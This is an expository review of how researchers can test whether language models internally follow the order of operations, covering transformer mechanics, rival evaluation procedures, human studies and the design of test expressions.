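# Testing whether language models follow the order of operations when they do arithmetic

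## What the question asks, and how a transformer reads an expression

The expression (4 + 3) × 5 equals 35, but a teacher who marks only the answer cannot tell how a pupil reached it. Schools teach pupils to add 4 and 3 first, then multiply the resulting 7 by 5. Another pupil might multiply 4 by 5 and 3 by 5, then add 20 and 15, without ever computing 7. A third might remember the answer from before. A fourth might estimate that the result is in the thirties and work out that it must be an odd multiple of 5, since 4 + 3 and 5 are both odd, which leaves only 35.

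The same difficulty arises with a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "(4 + 3) × 5 =", a model may well continue with 35, but that answer doesn't show whether anything inside the model ever represented 7. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model given 1 + 1 × 2 computes 1 × 2 before it adds, or works through the symbols from left to right. The correct answer, 3, rules out little beyond a plain left-to-right calculation, which gives 4.

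*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, collects cases in which models reach right answers through surface regularities and skip the intermediate step. In one case, models doing arithmetic treated operations as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, even where it did. This worked as long as the problems kept to a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the order of the premises.

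### The convention and the tree

The order of operations is the convention for grouping the parts of an expression. Parentheses come first, then multiplication and division, then addition and subtraction. Operators of equal rank group from left to right, so 10 − 4 − 3 means (10 − 4) − 3. An operator's rank is called its precedence, and × has higher precedence than +. Ordinary notation needs such a rule because it puts each operator between its operands (the numbers it works on), which doesn't by itself show which operand belongs to which operator. Without the parentheses, (4 + 3) × 5 equals 19 instead of 35, because the 3 now belongs to the multiplication. A simple pocket calculator that carries out operations in the order they are entered will still show 35.

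An expression tree shows grouping by its shape, so it needs no parentheses. The tree for (4 + 3) × 5 has × at the top, with a + that joins 4 and 3 on its left and the number 5 on its right. The tree for 4 + 3 × 5 has + at the top, with 4 on its left and a × that joins 3 and 5 on its right. The value of a part of the expression is called an intermediate result, which is 7 in the first tree and 15 in the second.

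Despite its name, the order of operations does not fix a sequence in time. In (2 × 3) + (4 × 5), either product can be computed first, or a machine could compute both at once. The tree suggests a procedure, here called tree-order evaluation, that computes each part of the expression before the operation that uses it. The convention does not require this procedure. The person who worked out (4 + 3) × 5 by adding 20 to 15 read the expression correctly and used another valid method to find its value.

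Whether a model follows the order of operations is therefore two questions. The first is whether it gives the value that the convention assigns, which anyone can check from its answers. The second is whether it internally computes the 7 and then uses it, which can't be determined from even a perfect score.

Researchers were asking the second kind of question before transformers became dominant. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) studied, among others, recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running memory. Its test language contained only the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. Because the language is so simple, researchers can write down in advance the strategies a network might use to solve an expression as it reads, then compare the network's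 internal states with each strategy.

### What happens at each position

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are short units of text. It then computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, describes this loop in plain terms. Leaving spaces aside, "(4 + 3) × 5 =" is eight tokens: two parentheses, three numbers, two operators and an equals sign.

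Models differ in how they split longer numbers into tokens. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that Llama 3 models give any whole number of up to three digits a single token, while Qwen models use one token per digit. A Llama model can therefore produce 35 in one step, while a Qwen model has to produce the 3 first and then the 5. By the time it produces the 5, the 3 is already part of its input.

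Each token occupies a position, and at each position the transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the residual stream. At the start it encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B), and each layer adds something to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

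An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It scores each position it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted mixture of their information to the vector at the current position. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at one position, including what attention heads have added to it, without drawing on any other position.

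*Assign and Add* (2026) shows this division of labour in a small model trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. In the second layer, attention at the final equals sign goes mostly to the two numbers the model must add, such as 7 and 9. The model then adds them in what the heads write to the residual stream and in the MLP that follows.

To predict the next token, the model takes the last layer's output vector at the last token position and converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In "(4 + 3) × 5 =" the last token is the equals sign. Anything the model computes at other positions can affect the answer only if some attention head carries it there. The last position may also do most of the computation itself. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that Llama-3-8B can add three numbers almost as well as usual when all the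 computation specific to those numbers takes place at the last token.

### Nothing flows backwards

For this question, the most important rule about attention in the models under discussion is that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. At every layer, the model sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), a project that trains a small model to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic, relies on this rule to keep the model's output unchanged when padding is added after the point where the model gives it.

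For an expression the consequences are quite concrete. Here is 4 + 3 × 5 = again, token by token.

| Token | Text available at its position | What the model could work out there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | nothing beyond the number |
| + | 4 + | that something will join the 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 | the sum 7, which may turn out to be useless |
| × | 4 + 3 × | that the 3 belongs to a product |
| 5 | 4 + 3 × 5 | the product 15, and provisionally 19 |
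| = | the whole expression | 19 |

In "4 + 3 × 5", the vector at the + is the same at every layer as it would be if the text continued with "3 − 1" or with something other than arithmetic. It cannot encode that the addition has to wait, because nothing in "4 +" implies it. The × is the first position where the vector could reflect the grouping. In a model with one token per digit, the 3 may not even be the whole second number, since "4 + 3" may be the beginning of "4 + 37". A measurement at the first operator can therefore reflect only that operator, its position and the text to its left, so it is not enough to show that the model follows precedence.

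Parentheses make the grouping easier to determine. In (4 + 3) × 5, the opening parenthesis comes before the +, so the vector at the + can carry the information that the addition is inside a group. By the closing parenthesis, 4 + 3 is a unit whatever follows, so a model could already have computed the 7 at that position, though whether it does has to be tested.

A transformer processes all the positions of a prompt in parallel, one layer at a time, so it doesn't finish with the + before it reaches the ×. The order of its computation is the order of its layers. For a multiplication to use a 7, the 7 must already be present in a lower layer, at the same position or an earlier one.

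### One forward pass, or many

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one next token. A model that answers "35" straight away, as a single token, has only one forward pass to do all the arithmetic. Mamidanna and colleagues call this mental math. They kept the answers in their experiments between 0 and 999, each of which Llama can write as a single token.

A model can also write out its steps before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. For example, it might write "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 5 = 35". Each token gets its own forward pass, and by the time the model has to produce 35, the 7 is already in the text. The attention heads can retrieve it like any other number, so the model only has to do a single multiplication.

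Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, formally distinguish explicit from implicit reasoning. In explicit reasoning, the model generates a series of textual steps from the question, then generates the answer from the question and those steps. In implicit reasoning, the model goes through a series of hidden internal states instead and outputs only the answer. Researchers can read the steps of explicit reasoning, although these may not reflect the computation behind the answer. To study implicit reasoning, they have to examine the activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output.

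Some evidence suggests that models delay computing intermediate values when they can write out their steps. Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a chosen quantity from the activations, on short chains of equations. According to *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which re-tested this work, those probes recovered the intermediate value 50.5% of the time before the written steps began and 95 to 100% of the time within them. The re-test got similar figures before the steps and, by a rule fixed in advance, found no evidence that the intermediate value was present that early. A model that answers directly must compute the value without writing it down, or find a shortcut.

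One case falls between these two. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes tests in which models had to immediately answer expressions such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − …), with five to seven operations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.2% right. When the prompt contained the same problem ten times, it got 60.4%. Adding a count from 1 to 100 after the problem helped about as much (58.7%), though it adds no information. Both additions give the model extra positions after the whole expression, where it can use every part of it. Nobody has yet looked inside the model to see what it does at those positions.

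The tests in the following sections mostly concern arithmetic without written steps, and for the most part a single forward pass.

### How well models do arithmetic now

When they can write long outputs, the best models rarely make arithmetic errors. In 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models, ranging from the strongest to a very small one, the same 220 problems, with up to 32,768 tokens of output for each. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three got every product right, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 (2025), found similar results. In its June 2026 update, three models correctly answered all 35 multiplications, which went up to nine digits by nine, whereas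 no model had solved the hardest one in May 2025.

As recently as February 2026, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reported that the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, lost accuracy as the numbers they had to add grew towards 100 digits. The decline was uneven, with GPT-5 doing better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

Results are more mixed when models answer without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5's 46.2% was among the better scores on those long expressions; GPT-4.1 managed 15.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 53.2%, but Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* points out that users cannot switch off that model's reasoning, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Small models with public weights, whose internals researchers can examine, are weaker still. Bolton and colleagues tested such models on 16,991 multiplications, the largest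 three digits by four, and allowed at most ten tokens per answer. Llama-3.2-3B got 25% right.

Most of the internal studies use short expressions with small numbers. With operands from 0 to 100, Mamidanna and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B's accuracy, when answering in a single token, at 99.4% on A + B + C and 93.2% on A + B − C. There is little doubt that a model can do arithmetic of this length, but how it does so is an open question.

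## Turning the order of operations into predictions that can fail

To test whether a model follows the order of operations, a researcher has to predict which numbers should appear inside it, where, and in what sequence. The convention specifies how the operations are grouped, but not when each one is carried out. In (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), it requires only that the two sums, 3 and 7, be multiplied.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, a study of how language models compute mixed expressions, write the rule as a recursion. The value of a plain number is the number itself, and for any two expressions E and F

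v(E × F) = v(E) × v(F)

with matching lines for +, − and ÷. They call v(E) and v(F) the intermediate results of the larger expression. A procedure that follows the recursion needs both of them before it can multiply, but nothing in the formula puts v(E) before v(F).

"Parentheses first" is a school rule of thumb. A pupil who starts 2 × 5 + (3 + 4) with the multiplication breaks the rule but still gets 17 by a valid route. Taking the acronym PEMDAS (parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction) literally can lead to wrong answers. *Perceiving Precedence* (Bye, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 ÷ 5 × 2, which equals 4 but comes out as 1 if the multiplication is done before the division. The researchers recorded every move that 837 American seventh-graders made in an online algebra game. Many of the students turned 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 into 6 + 3 × 2 and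 many others turned it into 2 × 3 + 6, both of which follow the convention.

So it would be a mistake to mark a model down for computing the right-hand product before the left-hand one.

### The rival procedures

Tree-order evaluation of 4 + 3 × 5 gives an intermediate result of 15 and then 19, while (4 + 3) × 5 gives 7 and then 35. Several other procedures produce the same final answers, or wrong ones that follow a recognisable pattern.

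A strict left-to-right procedure applies each operator in the order it appears, regardless of precedence or brackets. For 4 + 3 × 5, it computes 4 + 3 = 7 and then 7 × 5 = 35.

A running total is harder to distinguish from tree-order evaluation because it also gets the right answer. It keeps one provisional result for the whole expression and updates it at every number. On 9 − (5 − 2) the total goes 9, 4, 6, with the 2 added because the minus sign outside the bracket reverses the one inside. Tree-order evaluation sets the 9 aside, works out 5 − 2 = 3, and then subtracts to get 6. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* gives a longer example. In (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), after the 3, a tree-order procedure should hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket, whereas a running total should stand at 6. The recurrent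 network in that study fitted the running total better. Both procedures must keep track of signs, but only the tree-order procedure must also store unfinished results such as the 9.

Multiplication makes it awkward to keep a running total. On 4 + 3 × 5, the total is 7 after the 3, so the next step is to subtract the 3 and add 15, which gives 7 − 3 + 15 = 19.

Distribution multiplies each term in the bracket separately, as the pupil did when adding 20 and 15. Keeping a running total does much the same with a minus sign, turning 9 − (5 − 2) into 9 − 5 + 2. This is an ordinary way to handle signs. According to Scientific American's *2, 4, 6, 8, What Does Not Associate?*, people automatically read 5 − 4 − 3 as 5 + (−4) + (−3).

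Finally, a model might map the operands and operators directly to the answer without computing the value of any part of the expression. A memorised answer is the simplest case, and some learned shortcuts would count too.

The table applies these procedures to three short expressions. It also includes one more error, respecting precedence but ignoring the brackets. The last column treats each number as a single token and gives the earliest token at which the model could compute each value, since a position receives no information from later ones.

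| Expression | Procedure | Values, in order | Earliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 3 × 5 | tree order | 15, then 19 | both at the 5 |
| 4 + 3 × 5 | left to right | 7, then 35 | 7 at the 3, 35 at the 5 |
| 4 + 3 × 5 | running total | 4, 7, then 19 by way of 15 | 4 at the 4, 7 at the 3, the rest at the 5 |
| 4 + 3 × 5 | direct mapping | 19 | at the 5 |
| (4 + 3) × 5 | tree order | 7, then 35 | 7 at the 3, 35 at the 5 |
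| (4 + 3) × 5 | left to right | 7, then 35 | 7 at the 3, 35 at the 5 |
| (4 + 3) × 5 | distribution | 20 and 15, then 35 | all at the 5 |
| (4 + 3) × 5 | brackets ignored | 15, then 19 | both at the 5 |
| (4 + 3) × 5 | direct mapping | 35 | at the 5 |
| 9 − (5 − 2) | tree order | 3, then 6 | both at the 2 |
| 9 − (5 − 2) | left to right | 4, then 2 | 4 at the 5, 2 at the 2 |
| 9 − (5 − 2) | running total | 9, 4, 6 | 9 at the 9, 4 at the 5, 6 at the 2 |
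| 9 − (5 − 2) | direct mapping | 6 | at the 2 |

Some of these early values are provisional. For example, the 7 in (4 + 3) × 5 would be useless if a multiplication sign came right after the 3 instead of the closing parenthesis.

No single expression separates all the procedures. On (4 + 3) × 5, tree order and left to right produce the same numbers, so finding a 7 cannot show that the model understood the brackets. The other half of the pair, 4 + 3 × 5, does separate them, because it gives 19 in tree order and 35 from left to right. A 15 in (4 + 3) × 5 could come from distribution or from ignoring the brackets, whereas a 20 points to distribution. In 9 − (5 − 2), a running total and tree order both end at 6, but only the running total produces a 4 along the way.

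### Where a value could be, and when

The table gives the earliest token position at which a model could compute each intermediate result. A model may instead do all the computation at the equals sign, and Li and colleagues could read intermediate results only at the last token position. These earliest positions still help check the probe. If a probe appears to read 15 at the × in 4 + 3 × 5, something is wrong with the probe or the test set, because the model has not yet received the 5.

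Each method of evaluation predicts the order in which intermediate results appear across the model's layers. On (4 + 3) × 5, tree order puts the 7 in an earlier layer than the 35. Distribution puts the 20 and the 15 before the 35, but those two may appear in the same layer because neither depends on the other. On 9 − (5 − 2), a running total produces the 4 before the 6, while tree order produces the 3 before the 6. On (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), tree order puts both sums before the 21 but doesn't specify which sum comes first. Finding both in the same layer would therefore fit the convention, even though pupils write the steps one at a time.

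Direct mapping is the hardest of these to confirm because it predicts an absence. A researcher who looks for a 7 and doesn't find one may have looked in the wrong layer or used a tool that can't read numbers in the form the model uses. Not finding the 7 is evidence for direct mapping only if the same tool finds comparable numbers where they are known to exist.

Even if two values clearly appear in the right order, the model may not have computed the second from the first. For example, the 7 might appear in layer 12 and the 35 in layer 20 while the model gets the 35 by adding 20 and 15.

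### Three claims of different strength

"The model represents the grouping", "the model computes the 7" and "the model uses the 7" are separate claims that are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

A model represents the grouping of (4 + 3) × 5 if its activations distinguish an expression in which 4 + 3 forms a unit from one in which it doesn't. The intermediate result is present if a researcher can recover 7 itself from the activations, and not merely the 4 and the 3 needed to compute it. The model uses that result if its answer depends on it. If a researcher could change the 7 to an 8 and leave everything else alone, the model should answer 40.

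A model can satisfy one of these and fail the others. If it computes (4 + 3) × 5 by distribution, as 4 × 5 + 3 × 5, it has to use the grouping to know that the 5 multiplies both numbers, but it never produces a 7. In 4 + 3 × 5, a model might add 4 and 3 in case it needs the sum, then discard the result when it reaches the ×. A probe would find the 7 even though the model didn't use it to get the answer.

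A model can use the 7 in (4 + 3) × 5 without representing the grouping at all. A strict left-to-right procedure adds 4 and 3, multiplies the sum by 5, and gets 35, and it would do the same without the brackets. So even a successful intervention on the 7 doesn't show that the model follows the convention. The researcher also needs to test 4 + 3 × 5. If the model follows the convention there, changing the 15 to 16 should change the answer from 19 to 20, and changing a leftover 7 should have no effect.

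### What people do when they evaluate an expression

The evidence on how people solve such expressions is more complicated than Li and colleagues assume. In their account, people work step by step in PEMDAS order, and they ask whether models do the same.

The most detailed study of the order in which adults work is *Eye gaze reveals a fast, parallel extraction of the syntax of arithmetic formulas*, by Schneider, Maruyama and colleagues (2012). They tracked the eyes of 35 adults in three experiments. In the first, 13 people solved nested additions and subtractions of the numbers 1 to 4. The innermost bracket was on the left in half of the expressions, as in ((3 + 2) − 1) + 4, and on the right in the other half, as in 4 + (1 − (3 + 2)).

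In both kinds of expression, people first looked at about the same place, slightly left of centre, then looked to the innermost bracket and worked outwards. They took longer when the innermost bracket was on the right (5.55 seconds on average, against 4.62) and made more errors (10.3% against 5.1%), though those expressions also involved more negative results, which may explain some of the errors. Only 7% of fixations were on parentheses, while 57% were on operators.

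Brackets guided where people looked even when they made no difference to the answer. For 2 + (3 + (4 − 1)), which gives the same result when worked from left to right, people's eyes took almost the same route as in expressions whose brackets mattered. In the second experiment, with 13 other people, a multiplication sign replaced the innermost bracket, and their eyes again followed the tree. People took longer over these expressions but made no more fixations.

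This is good evidence that trained adults find the grouping quickly. *The cortical representation of simple mathematical expressions* (Maruyama, Pallier and colleagues, 2012), a related brain-recording study, estimated that visual regions could parse an expression in less than 180 milliseconds. The gaze data also suggest that people don't keep a running total, at least when the brackets are on the right, because someone keeping a running total would have no reason to start there. But gaze is only indirect evidence of what number a person has in mind.

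Schneider and colleagues tried to close that gap in their third experiment by comparing the time nine people spent looking at each step with the time the same people needed to solve it as a separate problem. The two times were closely related, with a slope of 0.94, and the researchers concluded that people extract the structure first and then carry out the operations one at a time. But all the nested expressions in this experiment had the innermost bracket on the left, so tree order, left to right and a running total all produce the same steps. The timings therefore support serial calculation but don't show which of the three procedures people used.

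People also rely on cues that have nothing to do with the rule. In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) varied the spacing between symbols in equations such as a + b × c + d = a + c × b + d and asked undergraduates whether the equations were always true. The letters had no values, so participants had nothing to calculate and the task measured grouping almost in isolation. Among the 44 people analyzed, accuracy was 38.7 percentage points lower with misleading spacing than with helpful spacing when the answer depended on precedence, and 2 points lower when it didn't.

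The same thing happens when people do have to calculate. For *The Alignment of Ordering and Space in Arithmetic Computation* (2007), Landy and Goldstone gave students problems such as 2 + 3 × 4 and sorted the wrong answers by the mistakes that could have produced them. An answer of 20 counts as a precedence error, because (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. Misleading spacing increased these errors more than it increased mistakes with a single number. However, sorting by answer can be ambiguous, since someone who answers 10 to 2 + 3 × 2 may have added first or may have misread the 3 as a 4.

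*Spatial biases in arithmetic* (Sroka, Obidziński and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered replication of a later experiment from Landy and Goldstone's *Proximity and precedence in arithmetic* (2010). It tested 201 adults on 200 expressions and found that people were slower and made more order-of-operations errors when the spacing was misleading. A few people had very high accuracy under helpful spacing and very high error rates under misleading spacing. A conference poster on the same experiment, *Spatial Biases in Arithmetic* (Obidziński, Sroka and colleagues, 2025), reports that without the 25 participants who scored below 25% in some condition, the effect on overall accuracy disappeared, but the effects on speed and type of error remained. Most people, then, usually apply the rule despite misleading spacing, but some mostly follow the spacing instead.

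Children have a different weakness. In the game that Bye and colleagues studied, the odds of a precedence error were 3.28 times as high when the leftmost operation could not validly come first, as in 8 + 4 × 4 × 8. On each of the two problems of that kind, between 15% and 22% of the students tried to add too early, but only 5.3% did so on both. This looks more like a habit that most of them can suppress, though not every time, than a fixed left-to-right rule.

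### Which human procedure to compare with

No single human procedure can serve as the standard. Teachers present the order of operations as the PEMDAS sequence, which is stricter than the convention itself. Schoolchildren's habit of working from left to right helps predict the errors a model might make, but it is not a standard for correct arithmetic.

The trained adult is a better candidate, but the comparison works only at certain positions. An adult sees the whole expression at once and can go straight to a bracket at the far right. At the + in 4 + 3 × 5, a transformer has no access to the multiplication that follows, so its failure to defer the addition there doesn't show that it lacks an adult's grasp of structure. At the equals sign it has access to the whole expression, so we can fairly test whether it finds the grouping and then works outwards from the innermost part.

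Even a trained adult doesn't always evaluate an expression in tree order. Someone calculating 27 + 58 − 56 may well notice that the last two numbers differ by 2 and answer 29 without adding 27 and 58. Someone calculating (40 + 3) × 5 may find 200 + 15 easier than 43 × 5. It is therefore safer to define tree-order evaluation as a procedure, test the model against that, and leave the word "human" out of the hypothesis.

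## Choosing the expressions and checking the answers

The rival procedures give different answers only on some expressions, so the choice of expressions determines which procedures a test can rule out. A good starting point is a small set of expressions that all use the same three numbers and two operators.

| Expression | Intermediate result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (4 + 3) × 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 4 + (3 × 5) | 15 | 19 |
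| 4 + 3 × 5 | 15 | 19 |
| 4 × 3 + 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 × (3 + 5) | 8 | 32 |

The expressions (4 + 3) × 5 and 4 + (3 × 5) contain the same symbols and have the same length. If the activations at the equals sign differ between them, neither the numbers nor the prompt length can explain the difference. Removing the brackets from 4 + (3 × 5) leaves the expression tree unchanged, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the bracket symbols. Changing 4 + 3 × 5 to 4 × 3 + 5 swaps the operators and keeps everything else in place.

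*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to arithmetic shortcuts. Each problem has three versions with the same template and number of digits. A shortcut works well in the first, helps a little in the second and doesn't help in the third. For example, 98 × 14 is easy to work out as (100 − 2) × 14, but 73 × 14 has no similar shortcut. The wording is the same in all three versions, so it can't explain a difference in accuracy between them.

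Deeper nesting usually makes an expression longer, so the effects of depth and length are also easy to confuse. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) separates them by testing long chains of 50 shallow expressions joined by plus signs, and single expressions with brackets up to seven levels deep. One of its chains equals 707449/1260, which a model could get wrong for reasons unrelated to grouping. Many test sets restrict division to avoid answers like this.

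Matched expressions can still have different answers. With positive whole numbers, (a + b) × c exceeds a + b × c by a × (c − 1), so a probe meant to detect grouping might instead detect large answers. Adding expressions with a different tree but the same answer addresses this. For example, (3 + 4) × 5 and 3 + 4 × 8 both equal 35. The first two numbers add up to 7 in both, but adding them is a step only in the first calculation.

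### Keeping the numbers apart

2 + 2 × 2 is a bad test item because the sum of the first two numbers and the product of the last two are both 4. A researcher who finds a 4 inside the model can't tell which operation produced it, and can't tell the operands apart either. Only the final answers are useful, because they differ between the two orders, with 6 for multiplying first and 8 for working from left to right.

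Other collisions are easier to miss. In 2 + 3 × 5, the sum of the first two numbers equals the last operand. In 6 + 2 × 4, the sum of the first two numbers and the product of the last two are both 8. Multiplying by 1 gives a number that was already in the prompt. Of the 729 expressions of the form a + b × c with operands from 1 to 9, only 358 avoid all collisions among the three operands, a + b, b × c and the two candidate answers. About half of randomly chosen expressions are therefore unsuitable. The expression 4 + 3 × 5 is suitable because its intermediate results, 7 and 15, and its candidate answers, 19 and 35, differ from each other and from the operands. Computing (4 + 3) × 5 by distribution would also produce 4 × 5 = 20, which differs from all of these numbers.

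### What the tokenizer does to a test

The tokenizer determines whether those numbers stay distinct for the model. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) groups Pythia and OLMo 2 with Llama 3, and Mistral and Gemma 2 with Qwen 2. Llama 3 gives a multi-digit number one token, while Qwen 2 uses one token per digit. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers above 999 every three digits from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4.

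If a model uses one token per digit, 15 and 19 start with the same token, so a method that reads the most likely next token at the equals sign gets 1 for both. Expressions work better for such models if every number, including the intermediate results and answers, has a single digit, as in 9 − 4 + 2. Working correctly from left to right gives 5 and then 7, while adding the last two terms first gives 6 and then 3, so none of the seven numbers repeats.

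The tokenizer also changes what the model has to work out before it starts answering. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit addition and varied separately how they received the numbers and how they had to produce the sum. When a model produced the sum as one token, probes could recover all three of its digits at the equals sign. When it produced the sum digit by digit, with the digits written in reverse so that no later digit could affect an earlier one, probes could recover only the next digit and were near chance on the others. In the usual order, where a carry can change the first digit, probes recovered the second digit 29% or 69% of the time, depending on how the model received the numbers, compared with about 10% for guessing.

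Large models show a similar split. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, probes could read every digit of the coming answer in Llama 3. In Mistral and Gemma, they read the first digit well but got the last one right less than 24% of the time in every layer. So failing to find a complete 19 at the equals sign in Gemma isn't evidence of a different order of operations. Gemma needs only the 1 at that point, plus enough of the calculation to determine whether there is a carry.

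How models split numbers matters when comparing them. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without pointing out the difference.

Brackets and operators can also cause trouble, because a tokenizer may fuse neighbouring symbols into one token. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of measures for comparing tokenizers, includes operator isolation, which counts how often an operator's tokens contain no other visible character, though they may include a space. A token such as ")*" would fail this test. If (4+3)*5 contained that token, there would be no position where the model had read the closing bracket but not the multiplication sign, and the multiplication sign would be a different token from the one in 4+3*5. Comparing the two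 expressions would then no longer test grouping alone. Spaces between the symbols usually prevent this, but the only sure method is to print the tokens of every item and discard families whose tokens don't line up.

### Spacing, wording and written steps

Spacing needs to be the same in every expression unless the researcher is varying it on purpose. People make precedence errors when spacing is misleading, and a model may well receive different tokens for "4+3 × 5" than for "4 + 3×5". The format of the numbers matters too. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested six number formats in arithmetic expressions. Correctly placed commas were harmless or even helpful for some models, but the other five formats generally lowered accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly with formatted numbers.

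It is also safer to write out every operator. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) gave models puzzles about number systems in which the plus is implied, as it is in "twenty-three". Most models did significantly better when the text included a familiar symbol such as +. Omitting a multiplication sign can make the correct answer ambiguous. For example, 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2) is 16 if division and multiplication go from left to right, but 1 if the implied multiplication goes first, as many readers assume. An answer of 1 therefore doesn't show that the model broke a rule.

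The wording around an expression can also affect the result, so researchers often use several versions. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) asked for the same sums with "How much is", "What is" and "What is the result of". Some prompts also change the method a model uses. Zhuang and colleagues found that, with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, models used a shortcut in fewer than 40% of their answers to four-digit problems that had one. Encouraging the models to use mathematical intuition and easy calculations made shortcuts more common and raised the accuracy of the more capable models by up to 15%. A test of the order of operations should therefore avoid any hint about how to calculate, including a reminder of PEMDAS.

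The simplest way to suppress written steps is to end the prompt with an equals sign and score only the next token, as Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did. Models without chat training may need to see the format first. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) put two solved sums of the same size before each problem for Gemma-2-2b, and found that more examples made little difference. *A Hybrid System for Systematic Generalization in Simple Arithmetic Problems* (2023) gave an OpenAI model one solved expression followed by an end marker, and stopped the output when the model produced the marker.

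A solved example such as (2 + 4) × 6 = 36 shows the model what brackets do. That is harmless in a study of how the model computes, but not in a study of whether it knows the convention. Limiting the output length doesn't by itself stop the model from writing intermediate results, because "7, so 35" takes only a few tokens. The test also has to require the model to give its final answer first.

### Sorting the wrong answers

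Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones, because many of them suggest which rule the model followed. The table lists the answers that five rules produce for four expressions.

| Rule | 9 − 4 + 2 | 9 − 4 − 2 | 4 + 3 × 5 | 3 × 4 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the convention | 7 | 3 | 19 | 17 |
| always left to right | 7 | 3 | 35 | 17 |
| always right to left | 3 | 7 | 19 | 27 |
| addition before everything else | 3 | 3 | 35 | 27 |
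| PEMDAS taken literally, + before − | 3 | 3 | 19 | 17 |

If the model answers 3 for 9 − 4 + 2, it may have added 4 and 2 first, but three of these rules would do that. Each of the five rules gives a different set of answers to the four expressions, so the model's answers to all four can show which rule fits.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from a model that wrote out its steps. The prompt defined a new convention in which addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, then asked for the value of (3x − 2) / (x − 2), with x = 0 in the worked solution. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, the denominator is −2, and the answer is 3. The model answered 1, the result under ordinary precedence, and its steps show that it multiplied before subtracting.

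Without written steps, a wrong answer could match the left-to-right result by accident. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. If the correct answer is 833, such a model is more likely to give 823 or 633 than 834. This makes 5 + 2 × 3 a risky test item, because it is 11 by the convention and 21 from left to right, and an error in the tens digit would look like a precedence error. 4 + 3 × 5 is safer because its two answers, 19 and 35, differ in both digits. It also helps to check whether the left-to-right answer appears more often than other wrong answers that an error in one digit could produce just as easily.

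Correct answers alone don't identify the method a model used. A model that gets all four expressions right doesn't always work from left to right, but it could be evaluating in tree order, keeping a running total or recalling answers. Recall is plausible with one-digit numbers because there are so few expressions. It can't explain every correct answer, since Levy and Geva point out that Llama 3 8B gets about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are about 10<sup>14</sup> such sums. Larger numbers therefore make recall less likely, but they also lead to more errors in individual digits.

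### Tests of precedence by answers alone

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, included an early test of this kind, with 2,000 random expressions that each had three one-digit numbers and two operations. GPT-3 got 21.3% right with several solved examples in the prompt and 14.3% with one. These scores don't measure precedence cleanly, because brackets change the answer to some expressions, such as 9 × (7 + 5), one of the published examples, but not to others, such as (2 × 4) × 6. The scores also don't distinguish a model that ignores brackets, and so answers 68 to 9 × (7 + 5), from one that multiplies badly.

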